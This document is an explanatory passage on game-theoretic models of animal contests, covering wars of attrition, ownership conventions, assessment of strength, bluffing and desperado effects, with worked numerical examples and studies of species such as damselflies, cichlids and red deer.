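The rule that intruders persist and owners leave also passes this test. Mistakes again lead to an average persistence of 6.7, but an owner that tried to outlast an intruder would lose 2 per unit of time, or 13.3 in all, for a prize worth 10, so it does better to leave. If the owner valued the prize at 25, it would gain by outlasting the intruder. Animals that believed they were owners would then hold out for 11.7 units of time on average, and an intruder would have to lose 11.7 to win something worth 10. The advantage shifts from intruder to owner when the owner's value reaches 20, where the two V/K ratios are equal.

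Selten's theorem that stable strategies are pure does not rule out these random persistence times, because both animals can believe they are the owner after a mistake.

This argument does not apply to the Hawk-Dove game because the threat there is fixed. An owner that plays Hawk inflicts a loss of D whenever it wins, and selection cannot gradually reduce D. In the war of attrition, the threat is a length of time, which selection can shorten. Parker, looking back in Grodwohl and Parker, accepts the proof that an arbitrary cue can settle Hawk-Dove contests, although his experience as a naturalist makes him doubt that it happens. He thinks he and Rubenstein showed that it cannot happen in a war of attrition when animals assess the payoffs accurately.

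### When ownership is a good guess

Accurate assessment is hard to achieve. Without it, the "owner wins" rule that Parker and Rubenstein described can persist as long as owners have the higher V/K in most contests.

Suppose that every animal values the prize at 10. In 80 per cent of contests the owner loses 1 per unit of time and the intruder loses 2, and in the other 20 per cent these rates are reversed. Rare mistakes again lead owners to hold out for 6.7 units of time on average. An intruder that knew it was stronger would gain 3.3 on average by outlasting the owner. An intruder that cannot tell which of them is stronger would expect to lose 1.8 per unit of time, or 12 in all, which is 2 more than the prize is worth to it. It therefore leaves, and some weaker owners keep their prizes.

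This protection depends on the intruder's ignorance, so better eyesight or more experience could remove it. But when the two sides are closely matched, selection for better assessment is weak, because an animal that misjudges a small difference loses little. The rule is therefore most likely to last among similar contestants, since an intruder that is much stronger can usually see its advantage.

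### Nalebuff and Riley's objection

So far V and K have depended only on an animal's role. In *The asymmetric war of attrition*, a 1981 working paper that became a journal article in 1982, Hammerstein and Parker also analyse a contest in which it is public knowledge who has more to gain. The economists Nalebuff and Riley (1985) drop this assumption in *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*. In their model, each animal knows how much it values the prize but not how much its opponent does. A hungry animal, for example, might value a piece of food highly without showing it.

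If the two animals have no visible difference to go by, private information makes the outcome more sensible, because each animal persists longer the more it values the prize, and the one that values it more wins. *War of Attrition with Individual Differences on RHP* (1998) reports a parallel result for strength. In its model, fighting ability varies continuously and neither animal knows its opponent's ability. The stronger animal persists longer and always wins.

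Nalebuff and Riley showed that a visible difference changes this, even if it has no effect on payoffs. Let ownership be that difference. Suppose that the values of both owners and intruders range evenly from 0 to 10 and that everyone pays 1 per unit of time. An animal should quit when the chance that its opponent is about to quit no longer justifies the cost of waiting. If an owner with value v₁ and an intruder with value v₂ quit at the same moment, applying this condition to both sides gives

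v₂/(10 − v₂) = c × v₁/(10 − v₁),

where c is a constant. Nothing in the model determines c, and every positive value gives an equilibrium. If c = 1, owners and intruders behave alike. If c = 4, owners are much more persistent.

| | Everyone behaves alike (c = 1) | Owners persist more (c = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Owner with V = 5 quits after | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| Intruder with V = 5 quits after | 1.9 | 0.7 |
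| Intruder that quits together with an owner with V = 2 | V = 2 | V = 5 |
| Share of contests that owners win | 50% | 72% |

Intruders quit early because they expect owners to hold out, and owners hold out because they expect intruders to quit soon, so each expectation sustains the other. Owners win 96 per cent of contests when c = 99, but intruders have the advantage when c is below 1.

The argument about rare mistakes doesn't rule out these equilibria, because it depends on the weaker side never having to carry out its threat. Here fights happen all the time, and each animal would lower its expected payoff by quitting at any other time. Nalebuff and Riley therefore conclude that each of these equilibria is evolutionarily stable. The exception is the extreme case in which one side never gives in and the other always leaves at once, since that equilibrium again depends on an untested threat.

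The range of equilibria also exists when the two sides have different distributions of value, and Nalebuff and Riley expect similar results for differences in cost. Owners that are weaker on average could therefore be more persistent. This limits the V/K rule. The advantaged side must win if both contestants can recognise which side that is, but if each animal's stakes are private, the payoffs alone don't determine which side will usually win. A visible cue such as ownership can then make one side more likely to win without deciding every contest. Nalebuff and Riley suggest that this could explain pecking orders in which lower-ranking animals occasionally mount a serious challenge.

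Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026), in *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information*, confirm that the basic game always has a continuum of equilibria when both sides draw their values from the same distribution. For some distributions, the equilibria differ in how persistent one side is relative to the other, as in the example above, and for others they differ in how many animals on one side give up immediately.

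### Attempts to narrow the range

Nalebuff and Riley themselves proposed a remedy, which is to assume a small probability that an animal becomes enraged and never gives in. Only one equilibrium then remains. If both sides have the same distribution of values, they behave alike in that equilibrium, and ownership has no influence.

Another remedy comes from *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions*, a 1996 paper by the economists Amann and Leininger. What the winner loses in the contest depends partly on how long it had planned to persist, so extreme persistence now has a drawback even for the winner. For example, an animal might sometimes fail to notice that its opponent has left and carry on.

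Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, studied sides that differ in expected strength, using both remedies and a time limit. In all three cases, as the change to the game becomes very small, the side perceived as weaker gives up almost immediately, even when the individual animal has more at stake than its opponent.

The earlier example of the owner and intruder shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the owner again loses 2 per unit of time and the intruder 1, but each animal knows only its own V, which is drawn uniformly from 0 to 20. If both animals had full information, the V/K rule implies that an owner with V = 10 would outlast any intruder with V below 5. In Myatt's model with animals that never quit, the same owner can outlast far fewer intruders.

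| Probability that an animal never quits | Owner with V = 10 outlasts intruders with V below |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 |
| 1% | 0.19 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 |

At a probability of 1 per cent, this owner beats only about one intruder in a hundred. The lower cost rate helps the intruder more here than under the V/K rule, because the owner must respond to intruders in general and cannot tell when a particular one has little to gain.

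Perceived strength depends mainly on how likely a side is to value the prize very highly. A side with a lower average valuation can therefore count as stronger if its valuations vary more. *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition* (Myatt, 2025) likewise finds that greater uncertainty about a contestant tends to make it stronger. A weaker owner could thus benefit more from a reputation for occasionally valuing the prize enormously than from valuing it moderately every time.

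*Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021) adds small costs of preparing for a contest and finds that play approaches an equilibrium in which both sides quit at random. When the stakes are public and neither side quits at the start, random quitting can favor the weaker side. The intruder must quit at a rate of 0.2 per unit of time to keep an owner with V = 10 and K = 2 indifferent between staying and leaving. The owner must quit at a rate of only 0.1 to keep an intruder with V = 10 and K = 1 indifferent. The weaker owner would therefore win two contests out of three.

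Two results cast doubt on whether animals would quit at random. Selten's theorem rules out random quitting as an ESS when the two sides always have different roles. Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2022), in *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information*, also find that random quitting disappears when payoffs fluctuate at random and the two sides would get different payoffs from quitting.

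Myatt's result predicts almost no fighting between sides of visibly unequal strength, yet dung flies do struggle with larger attackers. This may be partly because the weaker side leaves at once only when the change to the game is extremely small. Changing conditions can also keep a contest going. In *Evolving Wars of Attrition* (Gieczewski, 2023), the costs of fighting shift publicly and unpredictably during the contest. There is again a single equilibrium, but each side surrenders only when conditions have turned sufficiently against it, and under intermediate conditions both keep fighting.

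## What happens when strength has to be estimated

An intruder can usually see at once that a web or hilltop is occupied. Judging whether it could beat the occupant is harder, since strength may depend on fat reserves, health or a recent moult, which may not be visible. The override threshold of a/(1 + a) assumes that both animals know the intruder's chance of winning, but real intruders have to estimate it.

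Maynard Smith and Parker separate two kinds of uncertainty. An animal may misjudge the cue, for example by thinking a rival's horns are shorter than its own when they are longer. Or it may judge the horns correctly and still not know who would win, because the animal with longer horns sometimes loses. The override threshold already allows for unpredictable fights, but both animals still agree on who is larger. If they can misjudge size, each may think it is the larger one, and then they fight.

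### When animals misjudge who is larger

In Maynard Smith and Parker's model of misjudgement, half the animals are large and half are small. An animal doesn't know its own size and can judge only whether its opponent is larger, equal or smaller. This judgement is right two times in three, and it never confuses a larger opponent with a smaller one. So an opponent that looks smaller is smaller two times in three, and otherwise the same size.

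Suppose animals fight opponents that look smaller and give way to those that look larger. If the larger animal always wins a fight, this rule is stable when D/V is between 6/29 (about 0.2) and 18. Below that range, defeat does so little harm that animals also fight opponents that look larger, some of which are really their equals. Against opponents that look equal, animals always fight if D/V is below 1, never fight if it is above 8/3, and sometimes fight if it is in between.

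The upper limit of 18 comes from cases where two equal animals each mistake the other for smaller. When an opponent looks smaller, there is a one in three chance that it is an equal, and an equal has a one in six chance of making the same mistake. One attack in 18 therefore leads to a fight at even odds. Once D is more than 18 times V, the expected harm from these fights outweighs the gain from escalating in the other 17 cases. With V = 10 and D = 40, animals that follow the rule fight in one encounter out of 72, compared with one in 16 if they ignore size.

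The opposite rule is to give way to opponents that look smaller and fight those that look larger. It is never stable if the larger animal always wins, because D would have to exceed 26V to deter attacks on smaller-looking opponents, but above 18V no animal would fight a larger-looking one. If the larger animal wins only two fights in three, Maynard Smith and Parker find the opposite rule stable for D/V from about 2.3 to 18. With perfect information and the same odds, it would be stable for any D/V above 2, so misjudgement narrows the range at both ends.

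Maynard Smith and Parker are inconsistent about how accurate information affects such a rule. After presenting the model, they write that no such rule can exist if animals estimate size accurately. In their discussion, however, they list precise information among the conditions that favour it, and their algebra supports the claim in the discussion.

### How error and the cost of information protect an owner

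That model has no owners, but a small extension shows how misjudgement affects them. Suppose both animals know who owns the prize, V = 10, D = 40, and owners always fight back. The intruder would win a fight with probability 0.9 in the half of contests where it is stronger, and with probability 0.1 in the rest. An intruder that knew which case it was in would attack whenever it was stronger, because 0.9 is above the threshold of 0.8. The table shows what happens if it has to rely on its own judgement.

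| How often the intruder judges correctly | Chance of winning when it thinks itself stronger | Expected payoff from attacking |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 0.63 | −8.3 |
| 80% | 0.74 | −3 |
| 87.5% | 0.80 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.86 | +3 |
| 100% | 0.90 | +5 |

An intruder that correctly judges which contestant is stronger only two times in three should leave even when it believes it is stronger. An owner that would lose nine fights out of ten can then keep its prize because the intruder can't be sure enough of its advantage. If owners are stronger than intruders on average, the intruder needs even better evidence to justify a fight.

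Accurate information may also not be worth the effort of getting it. An intruder that could find out for certain who was stronger would attack in half its contests and gain 5 each time, so the information is worth 2.5 per contest. At 95 per cent accuracy it is worth 1.5. If the time, energy or risk involved in assessing the owner outweighs the value of the information, the intruder does better to leave without assessing it.

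Mesterton-Gibbons and Heap (2014), in *Variation between Self- and Mutual Assessment in Animal Contests*, model animals that choose how much to invest in judging an opponent. Each animal knows whether it is itself weak or strong, and strong animals always beat weak ones. Investing in information is stable only if getting an accurate reading reduces fitness little enough compared with fighting. When fights reduce fitness a lot relative to the value of the prize, weak animals avoid them anyway, so the information benefits strong animals, which use it to avoid fighting each other. When fights reduce fitness only a little, it benefits weak animals, which use it to avoid strong ones. If the test informs both sides, as a tug of war does, a weak animal may also reveal its weakness.

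Between these extremes, Mesterton-Gibbons and Heap find a range in which strong animals always fight, weak animals always leave, and neither makes the effort to assess its opponent, because the information wouldn't change what it does. An ownership convention can also remove an intruder's reason to assess the owner, if even a favourable result would not justify an attack.

### Learning who is stronger during the fight

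Maynard Smith and Parker also considered animals that start without knowing which of them is stronger and find out by fighting. The contest consists of rounds, like successive clashes between two rams, and the stronger animal wins each round with probability x. The prize is worth 10. Losing the first round reduces an animal's payoff by 1, and losing the next four reduces it by 2, 4, 8 and 16. The loser of a round can leave or continue, but the loser of the fifth always leaves. To simplify the analysis, Maynard Smith and Parker assumed that animals go by the result of the latest round only.

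| Stronger animal's chance of winning a round | Chance that the loser of a round wins the next | When animals leave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | After losing round 1 |
| 0.95 | 9.5% | After losing round 1 |
| 0.9 | 18% | After losing round 2 |
| 0.8 | 32% | After losing round 3 |
| 0.7 | 42% | After losing round 3 |
| 0.6 | 48% | 14% after round 1, 17% after round 2, 69% after round 4 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 28% after round 1, 72% after round 4 |

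If the stronger animal wins every round, the first result shows which animal is stronger, and the loser leaves. The less reliably the stronger animal wins, the better the loser's chance in the next round. When the stronger animal wins each round with probability x = 0.9, an animal that has lost the first round has an 18 per cent chance of winning the second. If its opponent would leave after losing that round, staying yields an expected 0.18 × 10 − 0.82 × 2 = 0.16, so the loser gains slightly by staying. At x = 0.95, the same calculation gives −0.86, so the loser leaves.

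When animals learn little about strength from the rounds, no single stopping point is stable. If two equally strong animals always stayed for four rounds, they would average −2.5 each, and an animal that left at its first defeat would do better. The population therefore settles on a mix of animals that leave early and animals that leave late.

Finding out who is stronger can use up much of the prize. At x = 0.7, every contest lasts three rounds and the losses add up to 7, leaving the contestants an average of 1.5 each. Under an ownership convention they would average 5. But an intruder that leaves gets 0, so it would gain by starting a contest with an owner that would stop after losing the third round.

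A more stubborn owner can deter the intruder, at least if the rounds aren't too informative. Suppose owners would leave only after losing the fifth round. At x = 0.8, an intruder that leaves at its first defeat expects a payoff of −0.6, and the other stopping points are worse. At x = 0.9, it expects +1.3. If it is weaker, it usually finds out in the first round and loses only 1. If it is stronger, it has a good chance of winning all five. Quick, reliable information therefore undermines ownership even when the intruder starts out ignorant.

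### The sequential assessment game

Animals can also test each other in less dangerous ways. According to Leimar and McNamara, Parker argued in the 1970s that behaviour such as pushing evolves to show who would win an all-out fight, and that dangerous fighting may follow if two similar rivals can't settle the question this way. The sequential assessment game, which Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar introduced in 1983, models how such testing could work. Each exchange of pushes or displays gives both animals an error-prone reading of their relative strength. They average these readings, and an animal gives up once it is sure enough that it is the weaker.

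Simulations in *The evolution of cooperative turn-taking in animal conflict* use a similar process, in which a contestant gradually accumulates evidence from noisy readings that it is the weaker one. Random errors partly cancel out as readings accumulate, but slowly, so a strength difference one third as large takes about nine times as many readings to detect with the same confidence. Contests between rivals of similar strength should therefore last longest.

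Such tests can be exhausting, as they are for red deer. In *Formation of Dominance Relationships via Strategy Updating in an Asymmetric Hawk-Dove Game*, Grewal, Hall and colleagues (2018) describe how a challenger starts roaring slowly, the other stag answers faster, and the two escalate until one retreats or they move on to walking side by side and perhaps to fighting. Roaring uses the same chest muscles as fighting, so it is a good guide to strength. But a stag can only find out how fast its rival can roar by roaring at a similar rate itself, which tires both animals.

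The model also predicts that contests between similar opponents begin with undemanding behaviour that reveals little about relative strength, then move to more demanding behaviour that reveals more. Leimar and McNamara report broad agreement with fights between males of the cichlid fish *Nannacara anomala*. Another test, *Weight asymmetry and sequential assessment in convict cichlid contests*, staged fights in which the larger fish weighed between 1.02 and 4.86 times as much as the smaller. The fish first displayed side-on, then bit, then wrestled with their mouths and circled. As predicted, contests were shorter when the weights differed more, although the behaviours overlapped in time.

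The model's central assumption is that animals learn about their strength relative to each other. Leimar and McNamara acknowledge that critics find this unrealistic for many species. A contestant may instead learn mostly about its own condition, or mostly about its opponent's.

When an owner is sure to fight back, an intruder needs to know how likely it is to win, not just which of them is stronger. With V = 10 and D = 40, it should attack only if its chance of winning is above 0.8. Intruders whose real chance is close to 0.8 would need the most readings to tell whether it is above that threshold, so ownership is most likely to decide their contests.

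### How long to go on assessing

*Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game* (Hall, Porter and Dawkins, 2019) models animals that meet the same opponent repeatedly. The prize is worth 1 at each meeting. A fight subtracts 0.1 from the winner's payoff and 0.2, 0.6 or 1.2 from the loser's, depending on the simulation. An animal starts by treating every chance of winning from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and it updates this belief after each fight.

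The most successful learners fought for a limited period and then settled into a stable relationship without fights. They took longer to settle when the chance of winning was close to a value at which the best behaviour changes. When the penalty for losing is 1.2, the best behaviour changes at even odds.

The best learners also needed some optimism. An animal without it estimates its chance of winning at one half, lowers the estimate to one third after a single defeat, and gives up. If the stronger animal loses that fight through bad luck, it also loses the prize at every later meeting. A more optimistic animal behaves as if it had already won four fights, so it gives up only after five straight defeats. Those defeats reduce its payoff by 6 in total, but the prizes from 1,000 meetings are worth nearly 200, even though later meetings count for slightly less. Too much optimism is also harmful,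 and the most aggressive learners did poorly when the penalty for defeat was highest.

These long periods of testing are worthwhile because the same animals keep meeting. An intruder that will never meet the owner again can use what it learns only once, so it has less reason to test the owner's strength and more reason to use ownership to settle the contest.

Hall and colleagues also found a strategy, "Grim", that does well against learners without estimating anyone's strength. An animal that plays Grim shares the prize until its opponent attacks, and then fights at every later meeting. A learner that attacks to test its strength therefore usually ends up worse off than if it had kept sharing, even if it is fairly strong. Their model has no owners, so it doesn't show that owners could use Grim to protect what they hold.

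### When bluffing pays

If rivals judge strength by appearance, an animal can gain by looking stronger than it is. Growing a mane may take fewer resources than growing a larger body. Maynard Smith and Parker analysed such bluffs by introducing a rare bluffer, which looks one size class larger than it is, into a population whose members judge each other's size correctly. The larger animal always wins a fight, and animals of equal size escalate with probability V/D. An "optimistic" bluffer behaves according to its apparent size, and a "pessimistic" one according to its true size.

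With V = 10 and D = 40, the expected payoffs are as follows.

| True size compared with the opponent | Honest animal | Optimistic bluffer | Pessimistic bluffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Equal | 3.75 | 10 | 6.25 |
| One class smaller | 0 | 2.2 | 3.75 |

Both kinds of bluffer can do better than honest animals here. The pessimist can spread whenever D exceeds V, because it never gets into an all-out fight. The optimist sometimes fights a larger opponent, which can make bluffing unprofitable if D is only a little above V. But if more than a third of contests are between animals of equal size, the optimist also spreads whenever D exceeds V.

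Maynard Smith and Parker show that once bluffing is common, a mutant that can see real sizes often does no better than the rest. With the same V and D, if two animals look equal but one is really larger, the mutant gains 4.7 when it is the larger and loses 2.2 when it is the smaller, a net gain of 2.5. If the two look unequal but are really equal, the mutant loses 3.75 whether it looks larger or smaller, or 7.5 in total. When it looks larger, it often holds back although its opponent was about to leave. When it looks smaller, it sometimes attacks an opponent that is sure to fight.

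Seeing through bluffs is therefore an advantage only if hidden differences are more than three times as common as false ones. In general, they have to be more than D/V − 1 times as common, so if both are equally common, seeing through bluffs is an advantage only when D is less than 2V. When injury is serious, a population can keep settling contests by appearance even if its members could learn to see real sizes. Appearance then works much like ownership, in that an animal acts on it because its opponents do. A population that judges by real size is also stable.

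In Maynard Smith and Parker's model, an animal that displays can retreat unharmed. Hurd's *Is Signalling of Fighting Ability Costlier for Weaker Individuals?* (1997) assumes instead that an attack can hurt an animal even if it flees. Signals of strength can then stay honest even if they take no effort to produce, because a weak animal that signals strength draws attacks from rivals that really are strong. If the prize is worth 10, a weak animal gains nothing by bluffing when it loses at least 5 more, in the same units, from being attacked by a stronger rival than from fighting an equal.

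Some owners bluff successfully. The mantis shrimp *Gonodactylus bredini* lives in cavities in coral rubble. After moulting it can't fight at all, yet it threatens intruders more often than at other times and often drives off much stronger ones. *Animal Contests as Evolutionary Games* (Mesterton-Gibbons and Adams 1998) explains this with a model in which neither animal knows the other's strength and a threat exposes the owner to worse injury if a stronger intruder attacks. In the stable outcome, the weakest and strongest owners threaten, and those in between don't. The strongest rarely meet a stronger intruder. The weakest have the most to gain from a threat because they can't keep the cavity any other way.

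### How the stronger can win without assessing anyone

Stronger animals may usually win even when rivals don't assess each other. Jim Marden and Jonathan Waage found that in territorial contests between male damselflies (*Calopteryx maculata*), the fatter male won more than 90 per cent of the time. If the males were assessing each other, contests should have been shorter when their fat reserves differed more, but they weren't. A male may have no way of judging his opponent's reserves, because damselflies store fat internally and Marden found no connection between fat and visible traits such as body length.

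Mesterton-Gibbons, Marden and Dugatkin (1996) built a model in which each male knows only his own reserves and decides what proportion of them to spend. Mesterton-Gibbons and Adams explain that the value of winning depends on how much the winner has left. If reserves vary enough across the population, it is stable for every male to be willing to spend the same proportion, at least half. Suppose one male has 10 units of fat, another has 6, and both are willing to spend half. The leaner male gives up after spending 3, so the fatter one wins with 7 left, even though neither knew the other's reserves.

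The two explanations predict different things about how long contests last. If males assess each other, contests should be shorter when their fat reserves differ more. If they don't, contests should last longer when the loser has larger reserves. Marden and Bob Rollins later staged more contests, and in the combined data the fatter male won 86 per cent of contests. Among contests longer than 500 seconds, the difference in reserves explained 14 per cent of the variation in duration, and the loser's reserves explained 29 per cent. Mesterton-Gibbons and Adams consider this inconclusive because both figures are low.

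The shorter fights between unequal convict cichlids do not prove that the fish assessed each other. *The Association Between Play Fighting and Information Gathering during Subsequent Contests*, a study of domestic pigs, cites Taylor and Elwood's finding that contests can be shorter between unequal rivals even if each animal considers only its own strength. A large gap in strength often means that the loser is very weak, and a very weak animal gives up early.

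An intruder that can't judge an owner's strength may still attack, because knowing its own strength may be enough to decide. *Hawks, doves, and mixed-symmetry games* (2000) proves that if animals know only their own size and sizes vary continuously, only those above a certain size fight.

Suppose that strengths are spread evenly across the population, that the stronger animal always wins, and that V = 10 and D = 40. An intruder stronger than 80 per cent of the population has at least a 0.8 chance of beating a random owner. The strongest fifth of intruders would therefore break an ownership convention and attack, even if every owner fought back.

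Most owners would then do better not to resist. An owner outside the strongest fifth that always fights gains 10 against four intruders out of five and loses 40 against the other, averaging 0. If it displays instead, it gets half the prize from the first four and nothing from the other, averaging 4. As owners stop resisting, more intruders attack, and the convention collapses. In the end only the strongest ninth of animals fight, whether owners or intruders, and ownership does not affect who wins.

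A convention can still survive a few confident attackers. With these payoffs, an owner that is sure to lose to any attacker still gains by resisting if fewer than one in nine intruders attack. Attackers become rarer if animals are also unsure of their own strength, or if luck matters more in fights, because fewer intruders can then count on a 0.8 chance of winning.

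## Losers with nothing to lose, and strong fighters who become owners

The override threshold treats V and D as fixed numbers, but in a real population both depend on how other animals behave. A territory is worth more if nobody challenges its owner, and an animal that retreats has more to protect if it is likely to find a vacant territory soon. Houston and McNamara (2006), in *John Maynard Smith and the importance of consistency in evolutionary game theory*, warn that payoffs chosen for one game in isolation may be inconsistent with the rest of the system. Their examples concern parental care, but contests over territory have the same problem. When V and D depend on behaviour, respect for ownership can disappear even between equally strong animals, and differences in strength can make intruders more likely to respect it.

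### The desperado effect

Suppose that every animal respects ownership, only territory owners breed, and vacancies hardly ever arise. An intruder that always gives way will probably die without offspring. Grafen points out that it therefore loses almost nothing even if it dies fighting, so D, the loss from defeat, is close to zero. V, the value of winning, is large because the winner can expect to keep the territory. The ownership convention requires D to exceed V, but V rises and D falls when animals generally respect ownership.

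Let T be the future reproduction an owner can expect, and W what a non-owner can expect if it never fights. If the loser of a fight always dies, V is T − W and D is W, so the override threshold a/(1 + a) becomes W/T. The table keeps T at 50 and lowers W, starting from the familiar values of V = 10 and D = 40.

| Non-owner's prospects without fighting (W) | V | D | Override threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
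| 40 | 10 | 40 | 0.80 |
| 25 | 25 | 25 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 40 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 49 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

If the threshold falls below 0.5, an intruder gains by attacking an equally strong owner. So even when every defeat is fatal, the convention works only if a non-owner's prospects are more than half as good as an owner's. If some losers survive, D is smaller and the non-owner's prospects must be even better.

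Grafen's argument depends on territories lasting for some time, breeding requiring a territory, and vacancies being rare. Small departures from these conditions make little difference, but the speckled wood butterfly (*Pararge aegeria*) departs from all three. Males occupy patches of sunlight on the woodland floor, which may disappear within two hours while new ones form elsewhere, and some mating probably takes place outside them. A male that gives way has a good chance of finding another patch, so the ownership convention could be stable in this species.

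Even a stronger owner faces these attacks. With W = 1, an intruder that would win only one fight in 20 still does better by attacking than by leaving. The owner can't deter it by displaying strength, because the intruder may already know that it will probably lose and still have no better option.

However, an owner that loses its territory joins the animals with no prospects, so it has as much reason to resist as the intruder has to attack. Kokko and colleagues note that desperation alone therefore does not predict a difference in aggression between the two. It leads to general fighting rather than the reverse ownership convention.

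### Why size creates desperados and age does not

Grafen calls a difference between animals "divisive" if using it to settle contests would make some of them lose for the rest of their lives. Ownership of a long-lasting territory is divisive when vacancies are rare, and so is adult size if it never changes. If size settles every contest and only winners breed, the smallest animal never breeds, so it has no future breeding to protect by retreating.

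This undermines the strength rule, which is stable at every strength gap only if D exceeds V. When defeat is fatal, a weaker animal does better by retreating only if its chance of winning is below W/T. With T = 50 and W = 40, that limit is 0.8, so the weaker animal always retreats. With W = 1, the limit is 0.02, so even an animal with a 0.05 chance of winning fights.

Medium-sized animals can expect to beat smaller rivals, so they may still do well to retreat from larger ones. The smallest animals should therefore be the first to abandon the strength rule, but only if they have some chance of winning. An animal that is certain to lose gains nothing by fighting, however poor its prospects. In *A High Aggression Strategy for Smaller Males*, Svensson, Lehtonen and Wong (2012) found that smaller nest-holding desert gobies attacked intruders sooner and harder than larger ones did. This is consistent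 with desperation but doesn't show that desperation was the cause.

Age works differently, because a young animal that gives way to its elders will one day be old itself. If it fights now and dies, it loses the offspring it could have had later, so D stays high. The opposite rule, under which the younger animal wins, is unstable because an old animal would lose every contest for the rest of its life and so have no reason to avoid injury.

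The same reasoning applies to how long an animal has belonged to a group, which influences rank among male macaques and zebras. A newcomer that defers to longer-standing members can expect later newcomers to defer to it, if it lives long enough and the group keeps receiving them.

### Minor prizes and the appearance of respect

Grafen accepts that ownership can settle contests over minor prizes. Maynard Smith's example was male lions, which respect each other's possession of females in heat. Access to females is vital to a male over his lifetime, but each contest is over only one. Suppose winning her adds 1 to a male's future, otherwise worth 49, and losing would kill him. The override threshold is then 0.98, so even a much stronger male does better to leave her with her current partner.

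Grafen expects serious fights over long-term territories, even at the risk of death. Why, then, do owners appear to win nearly all their encounters? If intruders always gave way, they would have no reason to approach a territory they knew was occupied. An intruder that approaches must be looking for a vacancy or for information about the owner.

An animal looking for a vacancy may provoke owners into showing themselves and then leave. One that has decided to fight may test several owners before attacking the weakest. If it tests ten and fights one, an observer records nine contests apparently settled by ownership and one fight. Grafen cites a 1974 model by Parker that captures some of this behaviour. In the fights that escalated, ownership itself gave no advantage.

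If this account is right, the better fighters hold the territories, and other animals avoid them because of their strength. Territories also change hands through real fights, not only when an owner leaves or dies. Grafen expects the total harm from fighting to be roughly proportional to the number of animals without territories, whereas a convention that every animal followed would prevent all such harm.

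Frequent fighting should also make a territory worth less, because owners often lose theirs, and make survival worth more, because a loser that survives may own one later. Disrespect for ownership therefore gives animals some reason to be careful again. Finding where this caution balances the incentive to fight requires a model of the whole population.

### A model in which fighting changes the payoffs

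Kokko and colleagues built such a model. Each owner produces one offspring per unit of time, and every offspring starts life without a territory. Non-owners inspect occupied territories at a fixed rate, and when an owner dies of causes other than fighting, the nearest non-owner moves in. When an owner and an intruder meet, each chooses to be "daring" (Hawk) or "careful" (Dove). The loser of a fight dies with a fixed probability. In the basic version, all animals fight equally well.

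This model derives V and D from the number of non-owners, how long owners live and how often vacancies arise, rather than taking them as inputs. All three factors depend on how much the animals fight.

For example, suppose owners and non-owners both die from causes other than fighting at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time, each non-owner inspects five territories per unit of time, defeat is always fatal, and owners always defend. The paper's equations then give the following results.

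| | No intruder challenges | 16% of intruders challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Non-owners per territory | 9 | 1 |
| Chance that a non-owner which never fights finds a vacancy before it dies | 10% | 50% |
| Offspring an owner can expect | 10 | 2 |
| Offspring a non-owner can expect without fighting | 1 | 1 |
| V | 9 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 |
| Override threshold | 0.1 | 0.5 |

If nobody challenges owners, an intruder with an even chance of winning expects five offspring from a fight and only one from waiting. Challenges therefore become more common. The fights kill many non-owners, which shortens the wait for a vacancy, and they shorten owners' lives, which makes a territory less valuable. When 16 per cent of intruders challenge, fighting and waiting both yield one offspring on average, and the population settles at that rate.

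A non-owner expects one offspring in both columns because the population size is steady and every animal begins as a non-owner. D therefore stays above zero, but V rises to 9, which has the same effect on the threshold as D falling to zero in Grafen's limiting case.

Kokko and colleagues call this balance "partial respect". Owners always defend their territories, and intruders challenge some of the time. Selten's theorem that stable strategies are pure doesn't rule this out, because it applies to contests with fixed payoffs. Intruders never fight each other in this model, but they compete for the same vacancies, so each challenger that dies makes waiting more attractive to the others.

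Complete respect, in which no intruder challenges, is stable only if the number of offspring an undisturbed owner can expect is less than one plus the probability that a defeat kills, and therefore less than two. Because a non-owner expects one offspring, this is the familiar requirement that D exceed V.

As fights become more dangerous, fewer intruders challenge owners, but some still do. In the example above, every intruder challenges when 40 per cent of defeats are fatal. The share falls to 68 per cent when half of defeats are fatal, and to 26 per cent when 80 per cent are. Desperados arise, and constant fighting is most likely, where defeats are rarely fatal, non-owners die young and find few territories, and owners live long.

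The number of animals in each role also determines how often each of them fights. Argasinski and Rudnicki (2019), in *Replicator dynamics for the game theoretic selection models based on state*, stress that payoffs per contest are not enough when one role is more common than the other. With nine non-owners per territory, the average owner has nine times as many encounters as the average non-owner. The simple Hawk-Dove analysis leaves out this difference because it treats each animal as the owner in half of its contests.

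### Why the reverse convention seldom evolves

With fixed payoffs, the reverse ownership convention is stable whenever the ownership convention is. *Possession is nine tenths of the law* (2021) concludes from this literature that people might be equally likely to settle on either. Kokko and colleagues reached a different result by asking where a population that started with constant fighting would end up.

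The model was run with 1,000 random sets of values for the two death rates, the danger of fighting and the rate at which non-owners inspect territories, with all animals equally strong. In 398 cases the population kept fighting constantly. In 592 it moved to complete or partial respect for owners, and in only 10 did it move to the reverse convention.

Kokko and colleagues prove that the reverse convention, in which owners give way to intruders, is stable whenever complete or partial respect for owners is, and sometimes when neither is, so instability doesn't explain why it was rare. An owner that gives way loses little because it can soon take a territory from another owner, while one that resists has to fight because every intruder attacks.

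Maynard Smith had suggested that animals in such a population would displace each other so often that they had no time to breed. The model includes this loss of breeding time, since an owner produces offspring only until an intruder displaces it, but the loss doesn't make the convention unstable. A rule that is bad for every animal can persist if any animal that broke it alone would do worse.

The outcome depends on whether owners or intruders first gain by holding back when everyone is fighting. Intruders often do, because the deaths of other non-owners shorten the wait for a vacancy. Owners rarely do, because frequent fights reduce the number of non-owners, and a territory with fewer challengers is more worth defending. An owner that stops defending also loses its territory to the next intruder and has to find another.

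In the 10 exceptions, owners died of causes other than fighting at an average of 44 times the rate of non-owners. An owner that gave up its territory was therefore much safer and had a good chance of taking another later. Kokko and colleagues consider this pattern of deaths extremely unlikely in nature.

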